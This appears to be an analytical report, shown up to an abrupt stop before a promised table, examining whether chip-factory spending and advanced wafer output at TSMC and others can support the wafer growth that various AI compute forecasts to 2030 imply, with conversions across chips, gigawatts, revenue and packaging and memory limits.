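# Can growth in chip-factory spending sustain the wafer production that AI compute forecasts assume?

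## Wafers, fabs and the question about AI compute

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which work together in data centres by the tens of thousands. A forecast of the world's AI compute in 2030 is therefore also a forecast of the output of a small number of very expensive factories.

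Those factories, called fabs, process wafers. A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm (12 inches) across for advanced chips, on which many chips are made at once. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips for other companies. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but own no fabs. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), sells no chips under its own name and counted 534 customers in 2025.

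A node is a generation of chipmaking process, such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm or 2nm. Each new node packs more transistors into the same area of silicon. The number is now a label rather than a measured size. TSMC, for example, describes its 4nm process as an enhanced version of its 5nm process. TSMC calls a node "advanced" if it is 7nm or newer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, usually counts only 5nm and 3nm wafers because current AI chips use those.

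### From blank wafer to data centre

In a compute forecast, "wafer supply" means processed wafers, because a foundry sells the processing. Raw wafers are not scarce. TSMC buys them from several outside suppliers, and in its annual report for 2025 it described supply and demand in that market as balanced.

A fab builds chips in layers. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the coating, and other machines etch the pattern into the film beneath. The fab repeats this cycle many times, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them, and the full sequence takes months. The finest patterns on advanced wafers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab can process only as many wafers as its slowest group of machines can handle.

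The finished wafer is then tested and cut into pieces called dies, which Epoch AI estimates takes one to four weeks. Each wafer holds dozens of usable AI dies. Epoch AI estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies pass on advanced nodes, with a lower share for larger dies.

A working die is not yet an AI chip. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks from separate memory makers, and a package that joins the two. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), in which the processor dies and the memory sit side by side on a shared layer of fine wiring. Packaging, assembly and final testing take roughly another eight weeks. If the packaging fails, the good die inside is lost too. Epoch AI combines all this in one formula:

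logic wafers needed = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A wafer with room for 60 dies yields about 40 finished chips if 70 percent of the dies pass the test and 95 percent of those survive packaging, or about 20 if each chip needs two dies. The chips then go into servers, and the servers into a data centre with its own power, cooling and networking. Epoch AI assumes about 10 weeks pass between a finished wafer and the sale of the chip; in a separate estimate, it assumed the die was made 16 weeks before shipment. Either way, wafers that a fab starts late in one year mostly become AI compute in the next.

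### Capacity, output and spending

Capacity is the number of wafers that installed equipment can process in a month or a year. Output is the number it actually processes, and utilisation is output divided by capacity. Output can grow much faster than capacity for a while if some equipment is idle. TSMC put its capacity at 16–17 million wafers in 2024 and 17–18 million in 2025, a rise of 3 percent, while its shipments rose 16 percent, from 12.9 million to 15.0 million, as it filled idle lines. At the midpoints of those capacity ranges, utilisation rose from about 78 percent to about 86 percent. For 2026 TSMC planned no increase in total capacity and expected to ship 16–17 million wafers, which would take utilisation to about 94 percent and leave little room to raise output further without more equipment.

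These totals are in "12-inch equivalents", so an 8-inch wafer counts as 0.44 of a wafer, in proportion to its area. They also combine the newest processes with decades-old ones, and the idle lines may not be the ones that make AI chips. AI server processors kept TSMC's 5/4nm and 3nm lines full in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures reported by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk (蘇, 2026). A flat total can also hide growth in advanced capacity if older capacity shrinks, and TSMC and Samsung have both begun to cut their 8-inch capacity, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC.

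Analysts often quote capacity in wafers per month, but compute forecasts require wafers per year. Multiplying by twelve gives the right annual total only if the monthly rate is constant. For example, analysts' figures used by Epoch AI put the capacity of TSMC's CoWoS lines, which also process 12-inch wafers, at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Twelve times the midpoint of the later range is 840,000 wafers, but if capacity grew steadily through 2025, the lines could process only about 645,000 that year.

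Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a year on buildings and equipment. Capacity accumulates over many years of this spending, less whatever the company has retired, so a foundry with flat capex still grows. Suppose it can process 100,000 wafers a month and each year's spending adds another 10,000. Capacity grows by 10 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second, and only 5 percent by the eleventh. Keeping the percentage growth rate steady therefore requires rising capex, even if equipment prices never rise.

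Chipmakers also spend the money well before they produce the wafers. The only key audit matter the auditors name in the accounts accompanying TSMC's *Business Report* (2026) is the judgement of when equipment still under installation is ready for use. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab but does not expect high-volume production there until the second half of 2027.

### Who makes advanced wafers

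Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced wafers. It took that figure from industry analysts, who may have included 7nm capacity, so it uses a range of 85 to 95 percent for 5nm and newer nodes.

TSMC does not publish wafer counts by node. Epoch AI infers them by dividing the company's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, about $20,000 for 3nm and $17,500 for 5nm. Its central estimates for 2025 are about 3.4 million 5nm and 3nm wafers at TSMC and 3.8 million worldwide. Its 3nm estimate is 4 to 13 percent higher than that of SemiAnalysis, another research firm, which is reasonably close given that nobody outside TSMC can observe the figure. By these estimates, fewer than a quarter of the wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 were 5nm or 3nm.

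TSMC's share looks smaller in the more familiar rankings, because they measure foundry revenue from both older and newer manufacturing processes. TSMC had 72.5 percent of that revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC claims 40 percent for 2025, but of a wider industry that includes packaging, testing and companies that manufacture their own chips.

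Samsung and Intel, the other makers of leading-edge processors, have the technology on paper but lack volume and outside customers. Both had 2nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's 3nm yields sat at 30 to 40 percent for much of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, and Samsung bought the main processor for its own Galaxy S25 phones from Qualcomm, which has it made at TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026 Samsung was still trying to raise its 2nm yield, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. Intel has long made chips mainly for itself. LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground* describes both companies as scrambling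 for 2nm business, with Samsung holding some orders from Tesla and Intel hoping for orders from Apple and Nvidia.

Because the market is so concentrated, TSMC's spending and capacity are a reasonable proxy for the world's advanced supply. They are also almost the only long public record of it. But relying on one company's data makes it hard to separate the economics of making wafers from that company's choices, including its caution about overbuilding.

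### The arithmetic of AI compute growth

The AI compute that a year's chip production adds is the number of advanced wafers, times the fraction of them that goes to AI chips (the AI share), times the computing speed of the working chips from one wafer (compute per wafer). The same holds for growth from one year to the next:

growth factor of new AI compute = growth factor of advanced wafers × growth factor of AI share × growth factor of compute per wafer

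A growth factor of 1.2 means growth of 20 percent. The example below uses invented round numbers and measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.2 |
| AI share | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Compute per wafer (H100-equivalents) | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
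| New AI compute (H100-equivalents) | 4 million | 9 million | 2.25 |

In this example, new compute more than doubles each year while wafer production grows by only 20 percent. The rising AI share contributes the most to this growth, but it cannot exceed 100 percent. If the share stopped rising in the third year and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, growth in new compute would drop from 125 percent to 50 percent. Wafer production would then have to grow by 80 percent a year to restore the earlier pace.

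The identity gives the compute that new chips add each year, not the installed total or the size of the largest training run. A developer can enlarge a run by training for longer or using a larger share of the world's chips. The identity has no separate terms for packaging or memory, but a shortage of CoWoS or HBM reduces the number of wafers that can become finished AI chips, which appears as a lower AI share.

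### The question

In a 2024 analysis of whether AI training could keep scaling until 2030, Epoch AI reported that the compute used in training runs was growing about fourfold a year. It projected that production of AI processor dies would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. It compared that projection with TSMC's record from 2014 to 2023, when capital spending grew by about 15 percent a year and wafer capacity by about 8 percent. It then used the ratio between those two rates to estimate how fast wafer capacity might grow if spending rose faster.

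Over six years, growth of 8 percent a year multiplies wafer capacity by about 1.6, while growth of 30 percent a year multiplies the number of AI dies by almost 5, and growth of 100 percent multiplies it by 64. Faster dies do not close this gap, because the projection is for the number of dies, not their speed. Unless dies shrink or yields improve a good deal, the difference has to come from AI taking a rising share of wafers or from wafer production growing much faster than it has in the past.

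In 2024, Epoch AI thought packaging and memory were tighter limits on AI chip production than wafer supply, because AI chips used only a small share of advanced wafers (about a tenth even in 2025, by its later estimate). By June 2026, TechInsights was describing a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity, with AI as a main cause.

Fab capex has historically grown more slowly than demand for AI compute, and wafer capacity has grown more slowly than capex. Can growth in capex still raise the output of advanced wafers fast enough through 2030 to support projected AI compute, once AI's share of wafers and the compute per wafer have risen as far as they can? This depends on how many wafers each extra dollar of spending buys and whether chipmakers keep increasing their spending.

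## How many wafers AI compute forecasts require

Few forecasts of AI growth count wafers. Some extrapolate the compute used in the largest training run, while others project the world's stock of H100-equivalents, the power that AI data centres draw, or a supplier's revenue. To work out the wafer growth a forecast implies, one has to remove the other causes of growth: faster chips, longer training runs, a larger share of the world's chips in a single run, and higher prices.

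### Converting chips and gigawatts into wafers

Epoch AI starts from the die. It assumes that a wafer yields 28 usable H100 dies after defects. Projections at the time had Nvidia shipping up to 2 million H100s in 2024, so:

2,000,000 chips ÷ 28 chips per wafer ≈ 71,000 wafers

That was about 5 percent of TSMC's yearly 5nm capacity. The number of wafers needed is sensitive to yield. With 40 finished chips per wafer, as in the previous section's worked example, the same order takes only 50,000 wafers.

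Later chips are faster than the H100, so growth in wafers equals growth in H100-equivalents divided by growth in compute per wafer. Nvidia's headline speeds overstate growth in compute per wafer, because its chips get faster partly by getting bigger. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that Nvidia's Rubin GPU would be six times as fast as the H100. Rubin would also have about 2.4 times as much silicon, so its speed per unit of area would be 2.5 times as high. Over three years, that is growth of about 1.35x a year per unit of area, compared with 1.8x a year per chip. The number of wafers needed depends on chip area, so 1.35x is the rate to use here, assuming yields hold steady.

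In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, speed per chip rises about 1.4x a year and speed per watt rises 1.28x. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the growth in speed per dollar at 1.3x a year. These rates are similar enough to confuse, but the per-watt and per-dollar figures are useful for estimating how much power and money a given amount of compute needs, not how many wafers.

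Forecasts in gigawatts need a different conversion, which Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, supplied in March 2026. Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that one gigawatt of Nvidia Rubin systems takes about 55,000 3nm wafers, 6,000 5nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would then take:

100 × 55,000 = 5.5 million 3nm wafers a year, or about 460,000 a month

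Epoch AI's central estimate is that 3.8 million 5nm and 3nm wafers were made in 2025 for all uses. About a tenth of those, or 380,000, went to AI chips. Reaching 5.5 million such wafers by 2030 would take growth of about 71 percent a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week in 2030. At Patel's ratio, OpenAI alone would then need 2.9 million 3nm wafers a year.

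The ratio does not stay fixed from one generation of chips to the next, because it depends on two things that both improve:

wafers per gigawatt = compute per gigawatt ÷ compute per wafer

Each gigawatt takes more wafers when a new chip generation improves performance per watt more than performance per unit of area, because the same power can then run more silicon, and fewer when the reverse is true. At the long-run rates above (1.28x per watt and 1.35x per unit of area), wafers per gigawatt would fall by about 5 percent a year. Single generations can differ widely from that trend because designers can run the silicon slower to save power or faster to save area, yields change with die size and node, and supporting chips can move onto the advanced node. Patel expects most of the processors, switches and network chips sold alongside the Rubin GPU to use 3nm wafers too, although they are not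 AI accelerators.

Estimates of the wafers needed per gigawatt of AI compute range from 21,000 to 61,000. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts for each H100, including its share of servers and cooling, so one gigawatt runs about 588,000 of them, which come from 21,000 wafers. In Dean's projection for 2027, an H100-sized piece of silicon draws about 1,300 watts, which implies 27,000 wafers per gigawatt. Patel's total for Rubin, counting both nodes, is 61,000. Part of the gap arises because the H100 figure counts only the GPU die, but that may not explain all of it. At these ratios, 100 gigawatts would take between 2 million and 6 million wafers. Growth rates are safer than levels to convert from gigawatts to wafers, because an error in the ratio cancels out if it stays the same from year to year.

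### Forecasts of the largest training run

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast extends the fourfold yearly growth in training compute to a run of 2×10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP) by 2030. That is about 5,000 times the compute behind Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Very little of this factor has to come from wafers. Epoch AI's own assumptions break it up roughly as follows:

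5,000 ≈ 3 (longer runs) × 2 (8-bit arithmetic) × 8 (faster chips) × 100 (more chips in the run)

The factor of 3 comes from training runs getting 20 percent longer each year, as they had since 2010. The factor of 2 is a one-off gain from using 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers that Meta used, because an H100 does twice as many operations a second on them. The factor of 8 comes from chips getting 40 percent faster each year for six years. The remaining factor of 100 comes from using about 1.6 million chips instead of 16,000.

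Growth in the world's chip supply accounts for less than half of even that hundredfold rise. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024, so Llama's 16,000 chips were at most about 1 percent of the total. For 2030, Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's production. A run needing almost 20 million H100-equivalents would therefore require about 100 million worldwide.

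Epoch AI's figure of 100 million H100 equivalents could mean either production in 2030 alone or the total stock at the end of that year. If it means production in 2030, output has to rise fiftyfold from 2 million H100s in 2024, or 92 percent a year. With compute per wafer growing 35 percent a year, wafer production would have to grow 42 percent a year. If it means the total stock, wafer growth of about 22 percent a year is enough. Both wafer growth rates are somewhat too high because the 2024 starting point leaves out Google's chips and those of Nvidia's other rivals.

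Epoch AI separately projected that the industry's supply of AI dies would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. If die size stays fixed, the number of AI wafers grows at the same rate. From 71,000 wafers in 2024, it would reach about 345,000 in 2030 at the low end and 4.6 million at the high end. The high figure is twice TSMC's entire 5nm and 3nm production in early 2024.

The range is so wide because Epoch AI built it from packaging plans, memory forecasts and revenue guidance. TSMC's packaging capacity had recently been growing by 30 to 100 percent a year. TSMC also expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50 percent a year, which Epoch AI cut to 35 percent in volume to allow for rising prices. That adjustment is rough, since the formula in its notes, revenue growth minus the 5-percentage-point yearly rise in TSMC's margin, would give 45 percent. A figure of 35 percent requires prices to rise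 by about 11 percent a year. Epoch AI also cut AMD's expected 70 percent growth in data-centre chips to about 60 percent in volume.

Epoch AI did state a wafer assumption. It projected a total of 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030, with output growing 5 to 20 percent a year, and allocated about a fifth of them to data-centre GPUs. At 28 dies per wafer, those 2 to 7.4 million wafers hold 56 to 207 million H100-sized dies, before counting any gain in chip speed. In Epoch AI's median case, one developer could put 100 million H100-equivalents into a single run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP. That figure is separate from the worldwide requirement of 100 million above, and is about five times what a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP needs. On these numbers wafers were not the constraint, and Epoch AI expected power to run short first.

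### Forecasts of the installed stock

*AI in 2030* projects that training compute will grow 4 to 5x a year, while the total installed capacity of leading AI chips grows only 2.3x a year. Training compute can outgrow capacity for a time because a frontier run uses only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it is under way. Epoch AI notes that the length of runs seems to have settled at around two months, so longer runs are no longer expected to add much to the growth in training compute.

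But training runs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's capacity indefinitely. If training compute grew 4x a year and the largest run stayed the same length, that run would use about 40 percent of capacity by 2030. At 5x a year, it would need more than all of it. Only the slower rate therefore fits the hardware forecast through the end of the decade. Soon after 2030, even 4x growth would require chip production to grow about as fast as training compute.

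Epoch AI attributes the 2.3x yearly growth in total computing speed to both more chips and better chips, but doesn't state how much wafer production must grow. For the total to keep growing 2.3x a year, the amount added each year must also grow 2.3x. Dividing by 1.35, the yearly growth in computing speed per wafer, gives wafer growth of about 70 percent a year. Chip prices don't affect this calculation because the forecast is in computing speed.

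Dean's forecast is nearly the same. It has the world's stock of AI compute growing about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, with 1.35x from chip efficiency and 1.65x from chip production. Dean derived the 1.65x from packaging and memory. Raw output of both would double each year, but Dean divided that growth by 1.2 to account for harder manufacturing.

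Because Dean measured production in H100-sized pieces of silicon, it converts directly:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI silicon, in H100-sized chips | 3 million | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Wafers, at 28 chips each | 107,000 | 196,000 | 321,000 | 571,000 | 893,000 |

The figure for 2025 is reasonably close to the 380,000 that follows from Epoch AI's later estimates.

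Dean also assumed that AI chips used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm production in 2023 and would need no more than about 40 percent by 2027, even if AI chip output doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity. Dean expected capacity to grow by about 15 percent a year and thought a wafer shortage before 2028 very unlikely. After 2027, Dean expected wafer supply to limit chip production and slow its growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. The shortage has come sooner. In July 2026, TSMC described a large gap between demand and supply and was trying to get more wafers out of every fab it had.

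The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since lowered its forecast of global AI compute. In 2025 it estimated 435 gigawatts by 2030, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario about Europe's position in AI. An earlier draft from Europe 2031 gives the group's newer figure as 300 gigawatts. The finished version extends the curve to about 370 gigawatts in 2031. It projects that growth in the stock of AI compute will slow from 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines.

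If growth in the stock of AI compute slows over time, wafer production needs to grow much less. Starting from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, growth of 2.2x adds 36 gigawatts in the first year. The last year adds about 73 gigawatts, so yearly additions double in five years, rising about 15 percent a year. Europe 2031 gives no wafer count, but if the number of wafers per gigawatt stays constant, AI wafer production rises at the same rate.

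Such comparisons should not mix growth in power with growth in compute. Other forecasts project that OpenAI and Anthropic will increase their data-centre power by 2.5 to 3x in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this means about 4x in H100-equivalents, because each new chip does more computation per watt. Wafer growth is closer to the growth in power than to the growth in compute. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the fastest-growing buyers, and the industry as a whole needs less wafer growth than they do.

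### Forecasts of revenue

TSMC's guidance carries more weight than an outside forecast because the company sees its customers' orders and builds fabs based on them. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, forecast on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (January 2026) that revenue from AI accelerators would grow at a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage rate each year from 2024 to 2029. At 57 percent a year, that revenue would reach about nine and a half times its 2024 level by 2029. Wei expected total revenue to grow by about 25 percent a year.

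There is no newer figure, but Wei's later remarks suggest the old one is too low. In July, Wei declined to give an updated number but said growth was "stronger than what we said before" on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October, Wei said the estimate might be conservative, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

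TSMC's guidance that total revenue will grow by an average of 25 percent a year over five years already looks out of date. Revenue rose 35.9 percent in 2025, and TSMC now expects growth of about 44 percent in 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), which reports on the October call. To keep the five-year average at 25 percent, growth would have to fall to about 16 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. Such a slowdown is hard to reconcile with Wei's statement in July that demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030.

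When revenue per wafer rises, revenue grows faster than wafer production. TSMC has not said how much of its guided revenue growth comes from higher prices. It calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and Wei ruled out the sudden four- or fivefold increases that memory makers have imposed. But AI chips are moving from 5nm to 3nm, and Epoch AI estimates that a 3nm wafer costs about 14 percent more. If that move were the only change, 57 percent revenue growth would mean about 53 percent wafer growth. Epoch AI's 2024 adjustment implies that revenue per wafer rises by 11 percent a year. At that rate, a $17,500 wafer would cost about $29,500 by 2029, and wafer growth would be about 41 percent.

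TSMC's AI revenue gives reason for caution about both results. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of TSMC's $122 billion revenue in 2025, or roughly $22 billion. At the estimated price of $17,500 a wafer, that would buy about 1.25 million wafers, more than three times the 380,000 that Epoch AI's estimates give. Either TSMC's figure includes much more than processed wafers, such as packaging, or AI customers pay well above the estimated price, or Epoch AI's count of AI wafers is too low. If packaging accounts for much of the difference, AI revenue could grow for a while as packages become more elaborate, even if the number of wafers barely changes.

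The guidance may also leave out demand for ordinary processors (CPUs). TSMC said in July that AI agents were reviving demand for CPUs in AI data centres, on top of the demand for accelerators. These CPUs use the same leading-edge nodes as accelerators, and Wei said that almost all the companies that design them are TSMC customers.

### The growth in wafers that each forecast needs

TSMC has given a growth figure directly in wafers, so it needs no conversion. The company has said that demand for AI accelerator wafers grows 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82 percent a year. Because supply is short, actual output may have grown more slowly than demand. TSMC's figure is close to Dean's projection that AI silicon grows by 75 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, and it lies in the upper half of the range that Epoch AI gave in 2024.

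Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip data. If wafers grew 1.82x a year, compute per wafer must have grown about 1.8x a year, which is faster than the 1.35x trend. Part of the difference is probably because the stock of computing capacity was small in 2022, so it could grow faster than yearly production. But if compute per wafer has been growing faster than 1.35x a year and continues to, the forecasts in H100-equivalents require fewer wafers than the table below shows. At 1.8x, the wafer growth that *AI in 2030* requires would fall from 70 percent a year to 28 percent.

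In the table, the rows for *AI in 2030* and the 100 million H100-equivalents use the 1.35x trend. The Europe 2031 row holds wafers per gigawatt constant, and the row for TSMC's guidance allows for revenue per wafer rising by 3 to 11 percent a year. All the growth rates are for AI wafers, not total wafer production.

| Forecast | Period | What the forecast says | Wafer assumption | Growth needed in AI wafers, per year |
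|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: needed for a 2×10²⁹ FLOP run | 2024–2030 | 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide | Stated | 22–42% |
| Epoch AI, 2024: expected supply | 2024–2030 | AI dies grow 30–100% a year | Stated | 30–100% |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2025–2030 | Installed compute grows 2.3x a year | Implicit | about 70% |
| Dean, to 2027 | 2024–2027 | Installed compute grows 2.25x a year | Stated | about 65% |
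| Dean, after 2027 | from 2028 | Chip production grows 1.25x a year | Stated | about 25% |
| Europe 2031 | 2026–2031 | 30 GW grows to about 370 GW | Implicit | about 15% |
| TSMC, revenue guidance | 2024–2029 | AI accelerator revenue grows by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year | Implicit | 41–53% |
| TSMC, wafer demand | 2022–2026 | AI accelerator wafers grow 11-fold | Direct count | about 82% |

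## How far AI chips can grow by taking wafers from other products

Half the forecasts in the table above require AI wafer production to grow by more than 40 percent a year, while TSMC's total wafer shipments grew by 16 percent in 2025. AI chips could grow faster than total output because they started with a very small share of the wafers. A product that uses 5 percent of a fab's output can double if the other customers give up about a twentieth of their wafers. Once it uses more than half, it can't double unless the fab's output grows.

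By Epoch AI's estimates, the world produced about 2.5 million 5nm and 3nm wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used 7.1 percent of them in 2024 and about 10 percent in 2025. Their wafers therefore rose from about 177,000 to 383,000:

2.16 (AI wafers) = 1.53 (advanced wafers) × 1.41 (AI share)

AI chips' rising share of advanced wafers explains a bit less than half of this growth. Other products as a group also got more advanced wafers in 2025, about 3.4 million compared with 2.3 million the year before. On these figures, AI chips took a disproportionately large part of the increase but had not yet reduced the number of wafers going to other products as a group. The 53 percent growth in advanced wafers may be an overestimate, because Epoch AI divides revenue by a fixed wafer price and so counts any price rise as extra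 wafers.

### How Epoch AI measures the share

Epoch AI's headline figure is slightly different, with the four designers using about 12 percent of 3nm to 5nm wafers in 2025 but over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM (by value). Epoch AI estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue by node, as described earlier. To estimate demand, it divides each designer's revenue by estimated selling prices to get the number of chips sold, then dates those chips to when the fab made their dies.

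It also adds chips that used wafers but brought in no revenue. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. It had also written off $1.9 billion of its H20 chips after the United States restricted their export in April 2025. Epoch AI converts that write-off into 600,000 to 700,000 chips. The number of chips is then converted into wafers using die sizes and yields.

Companies publish few of these inputs, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain one a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The reported share is the median result. The simulation allows for errors in the inputs but not for omissions. The model leaves out AI chips from other designers, the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres, and any inventory of Google's and Amazon's chips. All three omissions lower the estimate of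 AI's share.

The 10 and 12 percent figures both correspond to about 400,000 wafers used for AI chips. The 12 percent figure is higher because it assumes a longer delay between producing a die and selling the chip, so it compares AI chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

### From packaging and memory to wafers

At the end of 2024, packaging limited the output of AI chips more than processor dies or memory did. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the following quarter. Their small share of wafers therefore reflected how many chips TSMC could package rather than how many wafers they would have bought. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), by the chip industry trade association SEMI, describes half-finished wafers piling up ahead of the packaging lines, which limited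 how many new wafers fabs started.

TSMC then expanded its monthly CoWoS packaging capacity 2.6-fold during 2024 and 1.9-fold during 2025, based on the midpoints of analysts' estimates. Total capacity for 2025 was about double that of 2024. The number of AI wafers also about doubled, as one would expect if packaging limited their production. From the second quarter of 2025, the four designers used only 83 to 86 percent of CoWoS capacity.

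High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter limit in the second half of 2025. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but Nvidia's chips also used far more of it. Its B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100. The four designers bought about 66 percent of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Part of that rise was a one-time shift of supply away from other AI chips, because American export controls cut off much of China's HBM in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled it.

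HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. It doesn't compete for TSMC's processor wafers because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in their own memory fabs. These fabs use a different mix of machines, and Patel says a company can't quickly convert a processor fab to DRAM, or the reverse. So the wafers that phone makers give up at TSMC can't be used to make memory.

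HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for wafers, and it takes about three times as much wafer area per bit, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis. They expect the ratio to approach four with the new HBM4 generation. AI chip designers accept this because HBM is much faster. Patel calculates that one HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same stretch of the chip's edge would move 0.13 terabytes at best. With ordinary DRAM, most of the processor would sit idle, waiting for data.

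HBM is also an early case of AI having almost no share left to gain. The four designers were already buying nearly all of it, so they could get more only if memory makers took wafers from ordinary DRAM to produce it. In August 2025 SEMI thought memory makers would have a clear reason to do that when HBM reached 25 percent of memory revenue, up from 16 percent. But the shortage has since raised the price of ordinary DRAM so much that its margins rival those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect that AI customers will have to pay more than their current contract prices to get memory makers to switch more wafers to HBM.

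By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues saw processor wafers as the main bottleneck, and CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, as tight but easing. Packaging is easier to expand, and TSMC's customers can also use outside packaging companies or Intel's competing process. TSMC has little reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make, and analysts expected its CoWoS capacity to grow only about 1.4-fold in 2026. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply, along with 3nm and 2nm wafers.

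TSMC had raised its 3nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 but still couldn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). In October, TSMC's chairman said customers kept raising their orders as the company expanded, and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026).

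### AI's share of 3nm wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of 12 percent doesn't contradict this, because it is for 2025 and covers 5nm as well as 3nm. Most AI chips that year used the 5nm family, including those in Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. Epoch AI thought that Apple alone probably used more 3nm wafers than all four AI designers combined.

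The designers then moved to 3nm at nearly the same time. Nvidia is making the move as it switches from Blackwell to Rubin, Google has moved its TPU chips, Amazon has moved its Trainium chips, and AMD was already using 3nm. Chiam and colleagues also count the 3nm processors and network chips that go into AI systems alongside the accelerators.

TSMC makes about 167,000 3nm wafers a month, or about 2 million a year, and 60 percent of that is 1.2 million. This is three times the number of wafers that Epoch AI counted for AI chips on both nodes in 2025, even though it excludes the Blackwell chips still made on the older node. The broader definition and real growth explain some of the increase, but the comparison also suggests that Epoch AI's count might be low, as TSMC's AI revenue already did.

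AI customers can outbid others partly because processed wafers are a small part of the cost of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' chips used $52.1 billion of components in 2025, including $7.0 billion of processor wafers and $31.5 billion of HBM. The 15 percent rise in 3nm prices that TechNode reported would therefore add about 2 percent to the component cost of an AI chip.

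However, TSMC considers more than price when it allocates wafers. According to Patel, Nvidia got the largest allocation because it committed to non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did. When Google asked for more wafers, TSMC was sold out and could offer only perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

### When the share runs out

If AI wafers grow faster than all advanced wafers, the AI share rises each year by the ratio of the two growth factors. Suppose AI wafers grow 60 percent a year and all advanced wafers grow 20 percent:

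1.6 ÷ 1.2 = 1.33

The share then rises by a third each year. The time it takes to reach 100 percent is:

years = ln(100 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(1.33)

This gives 7.4 years from a starting share of 12 percent and 1.8 years from 60 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the growth rate of AI wafer production, if total wafer production keeps growing 20 percent a year.

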